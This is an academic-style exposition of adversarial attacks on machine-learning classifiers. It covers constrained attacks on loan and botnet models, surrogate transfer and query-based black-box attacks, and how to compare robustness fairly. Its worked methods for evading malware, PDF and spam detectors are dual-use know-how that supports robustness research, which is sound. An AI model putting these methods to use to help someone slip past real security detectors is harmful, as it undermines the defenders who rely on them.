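| Either of two rules | Smaller of their penalties |

The gradient attack, C-PGD, is PGD with the objective A(x′) minus the sum of the penalties. Only convex penalties enter the gradient, and a repair function fixes violations of the other rules after each step.

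An attack can still break a rule if the penalty for breaking it has too little weight. In the web-domain example, the gradient of A is (−4, 3). When x₂ is too high, the penalty for breaking x₂ = x₁/2 adds (0.5, −1) times its weight. With a weight of 1, the total is (−3.5, 2), so the attack keeps raising x₂ and breaking the rule. With a weight of 4, the total is (−2, −1), which lowers both features and keeps the record consistent. The objective of C-PGD adds up the penalties without separate weights, so they may be too weak to enforce the rules.

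Simonetto and colleagues tested C-PGD on a neural network trained on data from a lending company. They took 4,000 applications that belonged in the rejected class and tried to get the network to accept them. Ten rules, seven of them nonlinear, linked the features, and 19 features could not change. The methods they compared included plain PGD, PGD followed by a mathematical solver that looked for a nearby valid record, and MoEvA2, an evolutionary search that treats misclassification, distance and rule-breaking as separate objectives.

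| Attack | Obeys the rules | Misclassified | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0% | 22.20% | 0% |
| PGD, then solver | 2.43% | 0% | 0% |
| C-PGD | 61.68% | 22.03% | 9.85% |
| MoEvA2 | 100% | 99.90% | 97.48% |

A conventional test that reported only misclassification would have given PGD a success rate of 22%, although none of its records was valid. C-PGD also did poorly. If obeying the rules and fooling the network were independent, about 13.6% of its attempts would have done both. Fewer did, so the two aims seem to have worked against each other.

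C-PGD found no valid adversarial examples for a network that detects botnet traffic, where 360 rules link the features. MoEvA2 found one for every input, so valid examples existed and C-PGD missed them. Simonetto and colleagues attribute C-PGD's failure to the number of penalties, whose gradients can point in opposing directions.

They also tried adding rules as a defence. Each new binary feature records whether exactly one of two existing features is at or above its average, and a record is valid only if its new features have the correct values. Retraining with these features cut MoEvA2's success rate from 100% to 0% on the botnet network and from 97.48% to 80.43% on the loan network. However, the rules don't prevent any change to a real object, because the system would recalculate the new features. Part of the effect may come from the distance limit, since switching a binary feature uses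 up a full unit of distance, so an attacker whose real limit is not a distance might be less affected.

*Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* keeps the penalties but adjusts their weights during the search. Each rule has its own squared penalty and its own multiplier, a second weight that grows as the violation persists. At intervals, the attack increases the penalty weight of any rule that the current record breaks, up to a cap. This is the augmented Lagrangian method. Unlike penalties alone, it can enforce a rule without extremely large weights. The rules may be nonlinear but must be differentiable.

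In its tests from October 2025, the new attack and MoEvA2 had the same ℓ2 limit of 0.4. With 300 iterations and a small population for the evolutionary search, the new attack succeeded for 45.2% of loan records and MoEvA2 for 19.4%. With 625 iterations and a population ten times as large, MoEvA2 succeeded for 69.4% and the new attack for 56.6%, although each MoEvA2 iteration took about six times as long. On the four other datasets, their success rates at the larger setting were within about one percentage point of each other. Plain PGD scored 0% on the loans. Gradient attacks can therefore handle rules much better than C-PGD's results suggested, but on the loan data they still missed many valid adversarial examples that a longer search found.

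For two of those datasets, from water treatment and distribution plants, the attack's designers derived the rules from the data. They looked for a weighted sum of the features that stays close to zero in normal records, and required altered records to keep it low. Such a rule describes only what has been normal so far, so a valid record could break it.

### Searching through permitted changes

The remaining approach never creates an invalid record. Eykholt and colleagues treat each possible input as a point in a graph and each permitted transformation as a link from one point to another. The attack starts at the original, scores the inputs it can reach, and continues from the best ones until the label changes or it reaches its limit on transformations. It doesn't need the classifier to have a gradient, and it can handle categories such as the type of a credit score.

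In the web-domain example, suppose each transformation removes 500 connections and updates the average. The score falls from 3 to 1.75, 0.5 and then −0.75, so three transformations are enough. If the attacker can only add connections, each transformation raises the score by 1.25, and no sequence of them works. The free ℓ2 attack has a distance of 0.6 in both cases, so that distance does not show whether the attacker can succeed.

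Eykholt and colleagues applied the method to five mortgage-approval classifiers, using 1,000 approved and 1,000 rejected applications. The attacker could change at most two of seven categorical features. At each step, the search tried every permitted change and kept the five best results. It succeeded for all applications against logistic regression, a random forest and a neural network. Its success rate was 92% against a decision tree and 58% against a gradient-boosted classifier, which combines many small trees. Successful attacks needed barely more than one change on average. Random changes succeeded for only 14% to 38% of applications.

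The seven features include the applicant's age, gender and race. Changing these produces a well-formed record, but arguably one that describes a different applicant. The results show how much the predictions depend on these features, but they are weaker evidence of how a real applicant could deceive the classifier. The toolkit guarantees validity only by the user's own definition.

The numbers of categories allow 22 single changes and 185 pairs of changes, so each application has at most 207 altered versions. The evaluator could test them all, without a clever search, to find out whether any evades the classifier. This soon becomes impossible as the number of features and permitted changes grows, and the evaluator then has to guess which changes to try.

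### When "same meaning" has no formula

All three approaches need rules that a computer can check. For a program or an email, the most important rule is that the altered version still does the same thing or has the same meaning, and no formula expresses that. Even for programs, where behaviour is well defined, no algorithm can decide in general whether two of them are equivalent. Pierazzi and colleagues therefore count two programs as equivalent if they behave alike on every test in an automated set, although they may differ on inputs that no test covers. Plausibility is even harder to check, because it usually needs human judges, and nobody can consult them at each of a thousand optimisation steps.

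An evaluator can approximate the true Φ(x) with a set that is too narrow or one that is too broad. Allowing only manipulations known to preserve meaning ensures that every successful attack is genuine, but the set leaves out many changes a real attacker could make, so the classifier may look safer than it is. Accepting anything that passes a similarity test covers more of the real attacker's options but also admits objects whose meaning has changed, so the classifier may look weaker than it is.

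The second error can be larger than the test's general accuracy suggests. Suppose a test wrongly accepts one in a hundred messages whose meaning has changed. A search through 1,000 such messages will find about ten that pass, and the attacker needs only one that also evades the filter. The evaluator therefore has to check the successful attacks. If human judges reject a quarter of them, a reported success rate of 40% falls to 30%.

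Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly, in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, that the problems in language model research are less clearly defined than the older ones about small changes to images. This, they say, makes the problems harder to solve and progress harder to measure. The complaint is fair, but the older definition was clear partly because it left out meaning. Applying it to emails or programs would give precise answers about the wrong set of changes. An evaluator who publishes the permitted manipulations and the tests at least gives others a definite Φ(x) on which to repeat the attack.

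## Attacks without access to the classifier's gradient

Once an evaluator has fixed the objective and the permitted changes, the attacker still needs a way to tell which changes raise the objective. The methods available depend on κ, the attacker's knowledge. The black-box attacker studied by Demontis and colleagues can't query the classifier. Other black-box attackers can submit inputs and see the scores or labels it returns. Without the target's gradient, an attacker can either compute a gradient on a different model or estimate the target's gradient from its outputs.

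### How much of an attack survives the transfer

An attacker without queries has to attack a surrogate trained on similar data. Let a be the gradient of the attacker's objective on the target, and â its gradient on the surrogate. Under an ℓ2 budget of ε, the best linearised step on the surrogate is δ̂ = εâ/‖â‖. On the target, the same step raises the objective by about

δ̂·a = ε‖a‖ cos θ ≤ ε‖a‖

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. The right-hand side is what a white-box attacker would gain. The length of the surrogate's gradient cancels out, so a steeper surrogate is no more useful than a flatter one. The two sides are equal whenever the gradients point in the same direction, even if the models differ elsewhere.

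Demontis and colleagues derive two measures from this bound. The gradient size S is ‖a‖, which depends only on the target. The gradient alignment R is cos θ, the fraction of the white-box gain that remains after transfer.

In the running example, let g be the target. The gradient of A = −g is (−4, 3), so S = 5, and a white-box attacker with a budget of 1 lowers the score from 3 to −2. Suppose the surrogate's gradient is 60 degrees off and points along (−0.92, −0.39). This surrogate wrongly treats a high x₂ as a sign of malice, so the attack lowers both features and ends at (1.08, 0.61). Since cos 60° = 0.5, the target's score drops by half as much as in the white-box attack, to 0.5, and the target still flags the input. To evade it, the attacker would need a budget of just over 1.2 instead of 0.6. At 90 degrees, the attack would leave the score unchanged, and at larger angles it would raise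 it.

With the same surrogate, the share that survives is very different under other norms. The table assumes a budget of 1 in each.

| Norm | Step computed on the surrogate | Drop in the target's score | White-box drop | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | (−0.92, −0.39) | 2.5 | 5 | 1/2 |
| ℓ∞ | (−1, −1) | 1 | 7 | 1/7 |
| ℓ1 | (−1, 0) | 4 | 4 | All |

Under ℓ∞, the surrogate's error about x₂ makes the attacker move x₂ a full unit in the wrong direction. The same error has no effect under ℓ1, because the surrogate correctly ranks x₁ as the more important feature and the attack doesn't change x₂. The cosine is the right measure only for ℓ2, as Demontis and colleagues acknowledge.

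S and R describe the two models at the original input, but an attack with many steps ends at a different point. The third measure, V, is the variance of the surrogate's loss at a given attack point when the attacker retrains the surrogate on new samples of similar data. If three retrained surrogates have losses of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 on the same adversarial example, V is about 0.007. If the losses are −1, 1 and 3, V is about 2.67, and the example's success depends heavily on which sample the surrogate was trained on. The target was trained on yet another sample, so a high V suggests that the attack may not transfer. V does not come from the bound, and the case for it is more informal, but an attacker with enough data can estimate it without the target's gradient, which S and R require.

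Demontis and colleagues warn that S and V are comparable only between models trained with the same algorithm. R can be used to compare surrogates of any kind.

### Simpler surrogates

To test these ideas, Demontis and colleagues trained linear and kernel SVMs, logistic regression, ridge classifiers, small neural networks and random forests to tell handwritten 8s from 9s. They trained a complex and a simple version of each, and for most algorithms the simple version had stronger regularisation, the penalty on large weights. Each target learned from 5,900 images and each surrogate from 5,900 others. The surrogates used the dataset's own labels, so the attacker made no queries. The attacks altered 1,000 test images within ℓ2 budgets of up to 5. They repeated the experiment ten times with different splits of the data.

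On average, attacks computed on the simpler surrogates caused more errors on the targets. The difference was clearest at a budget of 2, and it held even when the surrogates had only 20% of their training data (1,180 images). It was significant at p < 0.01 for each of the five surrogate algorithms. With ten repetitions, a two-sided binomial test gives a value that low only if the same version wins every time, so the advantage was consistent, but the test doesn't measure its size.

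The explanation is that a complex model has a more irregular loss surface, with local maxima close to the original input. An attack can stop at one of these, and a target trained on other data may have no maximum there. A simpler surrogate varies more smoothly, and its gradient is more likely to reflect what all the models have learned. (As targets, the complex versions were also easier to attack directly.)

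The experiments also supported R. Surrogates whose gradients were better aligned with the target's produced perturbations more like the white-box ones, and their attacks achieved a larger fraction of the white-box error. An evaluator with both models can compute R without running any attack, so ranking surrogates by R takes little computation.

The second test used DREBIN, a collection of about 120,000 legitimate and 5,000 malicious Android applications. Its binary features include the permissions an application requests. Demontis and colleagues kept the 5,000 most informative features and let the attacker add up to 30 of them to each of 1,000 malicious applications, but not remove any. Simpler surrogates again transferred better. The p-values were below 0.01 for both kinds of SVM and for ridge classifiers. They were 0.02, which corresponds to nine wins out of ten, for logistic regression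 and neural networks.

These attackers knew less than a white-box attacker, but they still knew the exact feature set, including which 5,000 features were selected, and their data came from the same collection as the target's. An attacker who has to guess the features could be much less successful.

### The case of the random forests

A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees, each of which compares one feature at a time with a threshold. Its output is piecewise constant, so it has no useful gradient, and Demontis and colleagues therefore attacked the forests only through surrogates. Exact attacks on trees exist, but they use a different kind of solver. On the digits, small ℓ2 perturbations computed on most of the other models were enough to fool the forests.

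They looked inside the trees to find out why, and found one that classified an image as an 8 if a certain pixel was brighter than 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, and as a 9 otherwise. The attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028, or about seven of the 255 grey levels. The training algorithm picks thresholds from values in the data, so if a pixel is usually black in one class and white in the other, the threshold can end up very close to black or white. An ℓ2 attack changes nearly every pixel a little, so it is likely to cross at least one such threshold on every path through a tree.

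On DREBIN, the forests were much more robust. Demontis and colleagues attribute this to the ℓ1 limit, under which the attack changes only a few features and is unlikely to affect all the trees. That is plausible, but the two experiments differ in more than the norm. DREBIN's features are binary, so a tiny change can't cross a threshold, and the attacker was only allowed to add features. Isolating the effect of the norm would require running ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks on the same forest.

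### Recent work on transfer

The surrogates in these experiments were small. The neural networks had two hidden layers, with 50 neurons each for the digits and 200 each for DREBIN. Recent work on transfer mostly uses deep image networks and tries to improve the solver, so it is more useful for deciding how to attack a given surrogate than for choosing one.

It does support the idea that smoothness helps. Tao and colleagues (2026) describe several attacks that look for flat maxima of the surrogate's loss, for example by penalising large gradients. The loss at a flat maximum stays high if the target's loss surface is slightly shifted from the surrogate's, which is essentially the reasoning behind V. Other attacks randomly resize and pad the image during the search so that the perturbation doesn't depend on the image's exact size and position. Tao and colleagues also reported in 2025 that using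 past momentum to scale each step improved transfer between different network architectures.

A better solution on the surrogate is not always a better attack on the target. The 2026 paper attributes the fall in I-FGSM's transfer rate over twenty iterations to step sizes that do not shrink, but smaller perturbations may also have contributed. When an attack takes T steps of size ε/T, moves in opposite directions cancel out. If the directions were random, the mean squared change per feature would be ε²/2 with two steps but only ε²/20 with twenty. The longer attack could then produce a much smaller perturbation under the same ℓ∞ limit.

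Attacks on models that process images and text together now alter both inputs at once. According to the 2026 paper, they still find the perturbation with sign steps.

### Estimating the gradient from scores

An attacker who can query the target doesn't need a surrogate. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, estimate each partial derivative by moving one feature slightly up and slightly down:

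âᵢ = ( A(x + heᵢ) − A(x − heᵢ) ) / 2h

Here eᵢ changes only feature i, and h is a small number, 0.0001 in their experiments. In the running example with h = 0.1, the score is 3.4 at (2.1, 1) and 2.6 at (1.9, 1), so the estimated derivative of g with respect to x₁ is 0.8/0.2 = 4. Two more queries give −3 for x₂. These four queries recover the exact gradient because g is linear. For a smooth nonlinear function, the error shrinks in proportion to h².

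Estimating the gradient takes two queries per feature. The image network Inception-v3 has 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203 inputs, so one full gradient takes 536,406 queries, and an attack may need hundreds of gradients. Chen and colleagues therefore update only 128 randomly chosen features at a time.

Their objective is the Carlini–Wagner objective with log-probabilities in place of logits, because the attacker sees only the network's output. The objective's value doesn't change, because each log-probability is the logit minus a term shared by all the classes, and this term cancels when we take the difference. For example, logits (5, 3, 1) give probabilities 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. The log of the second probability minus the log of the first is −2, which equals the difference between the logits, 3 − 5.

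ZOO performed almost as well as the white-box attack. In error-generic attacks on digits, it always succeeded, with a mean ℓ2 change of 1.50 compared with 1.48 for the white-box attack. When it had to produce a particular wrong label, it succeeded in 98.9% of cases. A Carlini–Wagner attack on a surrogate succeeded in only 33.3% of error-generic cases and 26.7% of cases with a chosen label. However, the surrogate's training set started with only 150 images and was expanded with synthetic ones, so these results are weak evidence of what a well-trained surrogate could do. ZOO also used far more queries than the surrogate attack. On digits, it ran up to 3,000 iterations, or 768,000 queries, for each of up to nine penalty weights.

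Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, use natural evolution strategies (NES) to estimate the gradient. They draw n random directions uᵢ from a Gaussian distribution, and each direction changes all the features at once:

â = (1/2nσ) Σᵢ ( A(x + σuᵢ) − A(x − σuᵢ) ) uᵢ

The difference in brackets, divided by 2σ, measures how fast the objective rises along uᵢ. Directions with a steeper rise count for more in the average. Suppose the two directions drawn in the running example are (1, 1) and (1, −1). The score g rises at a rate of 1 along the first and 7 along the second, so its estimated gradient is the average of (1, 1) and (7, −7), which is (4, −3). The estimate is exact only because the two directions are perpendicular and equally long. Random draws give a noisy estimate, and for a nonlinear classifier the average of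 that estimate is the gradient of a smoothed version of the objective.

The estimate uses 2n queries regardless of the number of features. It can be useful even when very noisy, particularly under ℓ∞. Suppose that all 268,203 partial derivatives have the same size and the attacker has 100 queries. Measuring 50 derivatives exactly allows 50 correct pixel changes. The NES estimate gets the sign right for only about 50.5% of the pixels, but that is still about 2,900 more correct signs than wrong ones, so a sign step on all the pixels gains as much as about 2,900 correct pixel changes.

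Ilyas and colleagues attacked Inception-v3 with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, targeting a randomly chosen wrong label for each image. They also tested versions of the method for attackers who see less of the classifier's output.

| What the attacker sees | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities for all classes | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| The top label and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 |
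| The top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

When the classifier returned full probabilities, the median NES attack used about a fiftieth of the queries that ZOO's method would need to estimate one full gradient. Ilyas and colleagues describe NES as two to three orders of magnitude more efficient than earlier attacks based on gradient estimates. Part of that saving comes from solving a different problem, since ZOO looks for a small ℓ2 perturbation while the NES attack stops at the first success within its budget.

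If the attacker sees only the top label's probability, they can't see the desired label's probability on the original image. The attack therefore starts from an image that already has the desired label and moves it towards the original. It repeats two steps. It first tightens the ℓ∞ limit around the original as far as it can while keeping the desired label on top, then adjusts the image within that limit to raise the label's probability.

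### Working from labels alone

A label gives the attacker even less information, because small changes to the input usually don't affect it. In the running example, changing each feature of (2, 1) by up to 0.1 keeps the score between 2.3 and 3.7, so all these inputs get the same label and a gradient estimate based on labels is zero. An attacker who sees only labels has to work close to the decision boundary.

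Ilyas and colleagues again start from an image with the desired label. To replace the missing score, they add random noise to the current image many times and measure how often the network still returns the desired label. An image far inside the desired class keeps its label under most of the noise, while one near the boundary often loses it. They then use NES to estimate the gradient of this substitute score. The attack needs many queries because each gradient estimate uses many scores, and each score uses many label queries.

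The Boundary Attack needs no gradient estimate. It begins with a misclassified input, often far from the original, and proposes small random moves that go sideways and slightly towards the original. It keeps the new input if it is still misclassified and otherwise tries another move. Each query reveals only whether one move is acceptable, so the attack usually needs a great many queries.

HopSkipJump gets a direction from the labels:

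1. Bisect the line between the original and a misclassified input until the current point is close to the boundary.
2. Try n small random moves from there. Multiply each move by +1 if the resulting input is misclassified and by −1 if it is not, and average the results.
3. Step along this average, then return to step 1.

Suppose the attack is at the boundary in the running example and tries small moves along (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The classifier returns "legitimate" only for the moves along (−1, 0) and (0, 1). The signed average is (−0.5, 0.5), which is about 8 degrees from the true direction, (−4, 3). Each round takes n queries to estimate the direction, one for each halving in the bisection, and a few to choose the step size. A higher-dimensional input requires a larger n for an equally good estimate.

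### Moving a population towards consensus

Consensus-based optimisation also works without gradients, but it moves a population of candidate inputs. At each iteration, the algorithm computes an average of the candidates, weighting each by exp(αA), where A is the candidate's objective value and a larger α favours the best candidates more strongly. It then moves every candidate part of the way towards this average and adds random noise, which is larger for candidates further from the average. In the running example, with two candidates, (2, 1) with a score of 3 and (1.2, 1.6) with a score of −2, the average is (1.6, 1.3) for α = 0, (1.50, 1.37) for α = 0.1 and (1.21, 1.60) for α = 1.

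*Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (Roith, Bungert and Wacker, 2026; first released in 2025) connects this method to NES through a variant called consensus hopping, which discards the old candidates at each iteration and draws new ones around the average, with noise of a fixed size. The average then moves by a weighted sum of random directions, much as the current input does in NES. NES weights each direction by the objective, while consensus hopping weights it by the exponential of the objective, rescaled so that the weights add up to 1.

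Roith and colleagues prove that with infinitely many samples and a sufficiently smooth objective, both methods take approximate gradient steps. For a step of size τ, the error is of order τ^(3/2), so it shrinks faster than the step does. They leave the case of finitely many samples open. The proof also doesn't cover the original consensus method, in which the candidates persist from one iteration to the next.

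Their experiments agree with the theory. The table gives mean queries over successful attacks, except in the last row.

| Test | NES | Consensus hopping | Consensus-based optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs, chosen wrong label | 1,823 | 1,833 | 494 |
| ImageNet on Inception-v3, any wrong label | 1,388 | 1,390 | 417 |
| ImageNet on Inception-v3, chosen wrong label | 10,164 | 9,978 | 14,478 |
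| ImageNet on Inception-v3, changes to low frequencies only (success rate) | 68.7% | 68.1% | 19.6% |

Consensus-based optimisation needed 3,591 queries on average to make VGG-16 output a chosen wrong label, compared with 4,662 for NES. When the attacker could change only one pixel, which is a hard problem, it succeeded against Inception-v3 in 7.5% of cases and NES in 2.5%. These results don't fully support Roith and colleagues' conclusion that the method does well in easier settings and poorly in harder ones. How well the method suits the set of allowed changes seems to matter at least as much as difficulty.

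### Whether these attacks still solve the same problem

An attacker who can query the classifier for scores can maximise the same objective A over the same set Φ(x) as a white-box attacker. Only the information and the solver differ. The attacker estimates the gradient from the scores and can reduce the error in that estimate by making more queries. A surrogate attack maximises a different objective, Â, and applies the result to the target. More computation can improve the solution for Â, but it can't reduce the difference between  and A.

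Researchers often shrink Φ(x) to save queries. On ImageNet, Chen and colleagues optimise a perturbation δ of only 32 × 32 × 3 numbers. The function h(x, δ) enlarges δ to the size of the image and adds it to x, so most perturbations of the full image are no longer available. For one photograph of a bagel, ZOO found no adversarial example in the smaller space, even when any wrong label would do. It succeeded after Chen and colleagues enlarged the space in stages, even though they now required the label "grand piano". Failure to find an adversarial example in the reduced space is therefore weak evidence that the full space contains none.

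An attacker who sees only labels can't observe A, so Ilyas and colleagues use a substitute score as the objective instead. The Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump avoid this difficulty by solving the minimum-norm problem, where A = −‖δ‖ and Φ(x) contains only misclassified inputs. The attacker can compute ‖δ‖ without querying the classifier and needs one label to check whether an input belongs to Φ(x).

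The common problem does not include the number of queries, because κ, as Demontis and colleagues define it, covers only what the attacker knows at the start. An evaluator has to state separately what each query returns and how many the attacker may make. Price can limit that number. Ilyas and colleagues cite an image service that charged at least $2.40 per thousand queries, or $2,400 per million.

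An attack without access to the gradient can still find a better solution than one with it. Roith and colleagues attacked a digit classifier trained on adversarial examples, using an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 and a million queries spread over five runs. Consensus-based optimisation reduced the classifier's robust accuracy to 88.53%, compared with a published figure of 89.62% for white-box PGD. The two attacks may have used different amounts of computation, but both searched the same set of allowed changes, so PGD missed some successful ones.

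## Comparing the security of classifiers under a common attack problem

One classifier can therefore have two robust accuracies, depending on the attack. If a second classifier scored 89%, between those two figures, in somebody else's test, nobody could tell which classifier is more secure. To compare classifiers, an evaluator needs a reason to think that their results differ because of the classifiers and not the attacks.

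### What the comparison assumes

The common attack problem supplies such a reason, in the form of a short argument:

1. The evaluator attacks every classifier with the same objective, the same allowed changes, the same knowledge and the same amount of computation.
2. The solver comes equally close to the best possible attack on each classifier.
3. Any difference in performance under attack is therefore due to the classifiers.

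Both assumptions hold for two linear classifiers, such as g from the running example and h(x) = 5x₁ − 2x₂ − 4, the target of the earlier transfer attack. From the input (2, 1), the smallest ℓ2 change that evades g is 0.6, and the smallest that evades h is 4/√29 ≈ 0.74. Gradient ascent finds the optimum in both cases, so h is harder to evade from this starting point.

The evaluator controls the terms of the attack, and for a fair comparison the allowed changes have to be the same for the real objects, not just for their feature vectors. Suppose one spam filter counts words and another counts pairs of adjacent words. Inserting a word in the middle of a message changes one feature of the word filter but can change three features of the pair filter, because it breaks up one pair and creates two. With a limit of three feature changes, an attacker can then insert three new words against the word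 filter and perhaps only one against the pair filter.

A white-box test is the easiest way to give the attacker equal knowledge of each classifier. If the attacker has to use a surrogate, one classifier can look safer merely because its gradient is less well aligned with the surrogate's.

Even with an identical objective, an attack can be weaker against one classifier than another. For example, when one network's logits are much larger than another's, an attack using cross-entropy is weaker against the more confident network.

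The assumption about the solver is harder to check, because for most nonlinear classifiers nobody knows the best possible attack. Suppose that, for each of two classifiers, the smallest successful changes to four inputs have sizes 1, 2, 3 and 4. The solver finds these changes for the first classifier, but for the second it finds only changes of sizes 2, 4, 6 and 8. At a budget of 4, the evaluator would report robust accuracies of 0% and 50%, although the two classifiers are equally weak.

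Errors of this kind can only raise the measured robust accuracy above its true value on the same inputs, because a solver can miss adversarial examples but can't produce false ones. Suppose two classifiers keep 20% and 60% of their inputs correct under attack. A better attack on the first can only widen the gap. Only a better attack on the second could change the ranking, so an evaluator with time to spare should use it to improve that attack.

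### Why one budget can mislead

A security evaluation curve plots a classifier's performance under attack against the budget ε. At ε = 0, it shows performance on unaltered inputs. Suppose an evaluator attacks classifiers A and B with the same five inputs, and the smallest successful changes, one for each input, are 0.2, 0.4, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.6 for A, and 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 for B. The table gives points on the two curves.

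| Budget ε | Robust accuracy of A | Robust accuracy of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 80% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 60% | 80% |
| 1.0 | 60% | 20% |
| 1.25 | 40% | 0% |
| 1.5 | 20% | 0% |

An evaluator who tests only at ε = 0.5 concludes that B is far more secure, and one who tests only at ε = 1.0 concludes the opposite. Both measurements are correct, but the curves cross between 0.75 and 1.0, so neither classifier is more secure at every budget. If the threat model sets a limit on ε, the evaluator can compare the classifiers at that limit. Otherwise, the result of the comparison depends on the ε the evaluator chooses.

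The ranking of attacks can also change with the budget. Liu and colleagues attacked a network trained on adversarial examples, using PGD and a version of the Carlini–Wagner attack confined to a fixed budget. With an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, Carlini–Wagner had the higher success rate, at 32.6% against 31.5%. PGD was slightly ahead at 8/255, and at 16/255 it led by 92.1% to 90.9%.

The area under a curve summarises it in one number. If the classifier gets every unaltered input right, this area is the mean size of the smallest successful change to each input, which is 0.96 for A and 0.90 for B. A scores slightly higher, although very small changes defeat it on two of the five inputs.

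The area also depends on the classifier's accuracy before any attack, so Cinà and colleagues warn against comparing areas across models. Suppose one classifier gets all its inputs right and an attacker must change each by 1.0 to cause a mistake, while another gets only 80% right and each of those needs a change of 1.2. The areas are 1.0 and 0.96. The second classifier has the smaller area because it makes mistakes even without an attack, although an attacker needs larger changes to cause more of them.

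Comparisons of detectors usually also set each threshold to give the same false positive rate, because a defender can always make evasion harder by flagging more inputs. False positives are legitimate inputs flagged as malicious. In the running example, lowering the threshold from 0 to −2 raises the smallest successful ℓ2 change from 0.6 to 1, but the detector then also flags every legitimate input with a score between −2 and 0.

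### The PDF detectors of 2013

Biggio and colleagues compared classifiers in this way when they introduced their gradient attack. They took 500 malicious PDF files from a malware collection and 500 benign ones from the web, split them at random into 500 for training and 500 for testing, and repeated the split five times. On each training set they trained linear SVMs, SVMs with an RBF kernel, and neural networks with one hidden layer.

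The attacker could add up to 50 keywords to a malicious file but remove none. For each number of added keywords, Biggio and colleagues plotted the share of malicious files that each detector missed, with the false-positive rate fixed at 0.5%. The attacks on all the detectors used the same objective, allowed changes and solver.

The linear SVMs missed almost every malicious file after 5 to 10 added keywords, whatever the strength of their regularisation. The gradient of a linear score is constant, so the attack keeps adding the keyword that lowers the score most, and switches to another only if that keyword's count reaches its upper limit. The SVMs with an RBF kernel took more added keywords to evade, and the neural networks seemed much more robust than either kind of SVM.

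Biggio and colleagues attributed the neural network's apparent security in these curves to its score being nearly flat away from the decision boundary. The search stopped after a few steps for most malicious files, and for many of them it couldn't start. Although the attack was defined on the same terms for both types of classifier, the solver came much closer to the optimum on the linear SVMs than on the networks.

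The form of the network's score makes this easy to see. The score is 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where s is a weighted sum of the hidden neurons' outputs. If an attacker brings s down from 12 to 10, the score falls only from 0.999994 to 0.99995, so the search appears to make no progress. Yet s and the score rank all possible files in the same order. An attacker who minimised s would be looking for the same file, without this source of flatness. (The hidden neurons can flatten s as well, so the change might not be enough.)

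The curves for attacks with the mimicry term support their explanation. The term gives the search a direction even where the score is flat, and the neural networks missed many more malicious files when the attack used it. But the term weakened the attack on linear SVMs, so using it against every classifier would have unfairly favoured linear SVMs instead.

An evaluator with both sets of results should take the more successful attack for each classifier at each budget. Biggio and colleagues plotted the two sets separately and gave no final ranking. The best-supported finding is that the linear SVMs were weak, because the attack evaded them in practice and a better solver could only have made them look worse. It is still uncertain how much safer the nonlinear detectors were.

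The study also varied the attacker's knowledge while keeping everything else the same. One attacker knew the features and the type of classifier but not the trained model, and trained a surrogate on 100 files labelled by the target. Hiding the trained model offered little protection, because without the mimicry term this attacker evaded the detectors only slightly less often than one who knew them completely.

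The test sets were small by current standards, with about 250 benign files each. A false positive rate of 0.5% therefore corresponds to roughly one file, and the threshold depended heavily on the one or two benign files with the highest scores. Averaging over five splits helps, but small differences between the curves mean little.

### Simple and complex versions of one classifier

The later study of transfer by Demontis and colleagues also contains white-box curves for simple and complex versions of every classifier except the random forests. The two versions of each had similar accuracy on unaltered inputs. The curves show the error rate for the digits and, for the Android applications, the share of malware that evades detection, again with false positives at 0.5%.

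For all five algorithms, the simpler model was more secure (p < 0.01 in each case) at a budget of 1 on the digits and 5 added features on the applications. As in the transfer tests, a p-value that low means the complex model did worse in all ten repetitions.

Weaknesses in the solver are unlikely to explain this result. Gradient ascent is more likely to get stuck on a complex model, which would make that model look safer than it is. The complex models still looked less safe, so a perfect solver would probably have shown a larger difference between the two versions.

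Demontis and colleagues also report that nonlinear classifiers tended to be less vulnerable than linear ones. However, their solver can find the exact optimum for a linear classifier but can stop short of it for a nonlinear one, even with a second starting point. Some of the nonlinear classifiers' apparent advantage may therefore be due to the solver missing the strongest attack.

Classifiers can also be compared by the size of their input gradients, without running an attack, since a larger gradient means that a small change to the input can have a larger effect. This worked within one learning algorithm, when Demontis and colleagues found that increasing the regularisation of a neural network reduced both its average gradient and its error rate under attack.

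Comparing gradient sizes across algorithms does not show which is more secure, as they warn. The complex version of logistic regression had the largest gradients of all the models in the digit experiment, but it was not the most vulnerable. One reason is that gradient size depends on the scale of the score. Multiplying g by ten in the running example increases the length of its gradient from 5 to 50, but the score at (2, 1) also rises from 3 to 30, so the smallest successful change is still 0.6. For a linear classifier, security depends on the ratio of the score to the length of the gradient.

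### A better solver can shrink the gap

Recent results on image networks show how much of a measured difference in security between classifiers can be due to the attack. Liu and colleagues tested several ways of training a network on adversarial examples. The table gives attack success rates against two versions of a ResNet-34 network for small colour photographs, at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. One version used plain adversarial training, and the other used a later variant called MART.

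| Attack | Plain adversarial training | MART | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 56.55% | 48.47% | 8.08 |
| APGD | 57.28% | 49.37% | 7.91 |
| Carlini–Wagner, fixed budget | 56.28% | 53.70% | 2.58 |
| SDM | 58.79% | 54.43% | 4.36 |

PGD and Carlini–Wagner are almost equally strong against plain adversarial training, but PGD is five points weaker against MART. Measured with PGD alone, MART's advantage over plain adversarial training is eight points. It is just over four points under SDM, the attack that Liu and colleagues introduced, which found the most adversarial examples for both networks. For a larger network, WideResNet-28-10, the advantage falls from 6.4 points under PGD to 1.7 under SDM.

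Carlini–Wagner gives the smallest gap in the table, 2.58, because it missed more adversarial examples for plain adversarial training than for MART. SDM gives a better estimate because its figures are higher in both columns.

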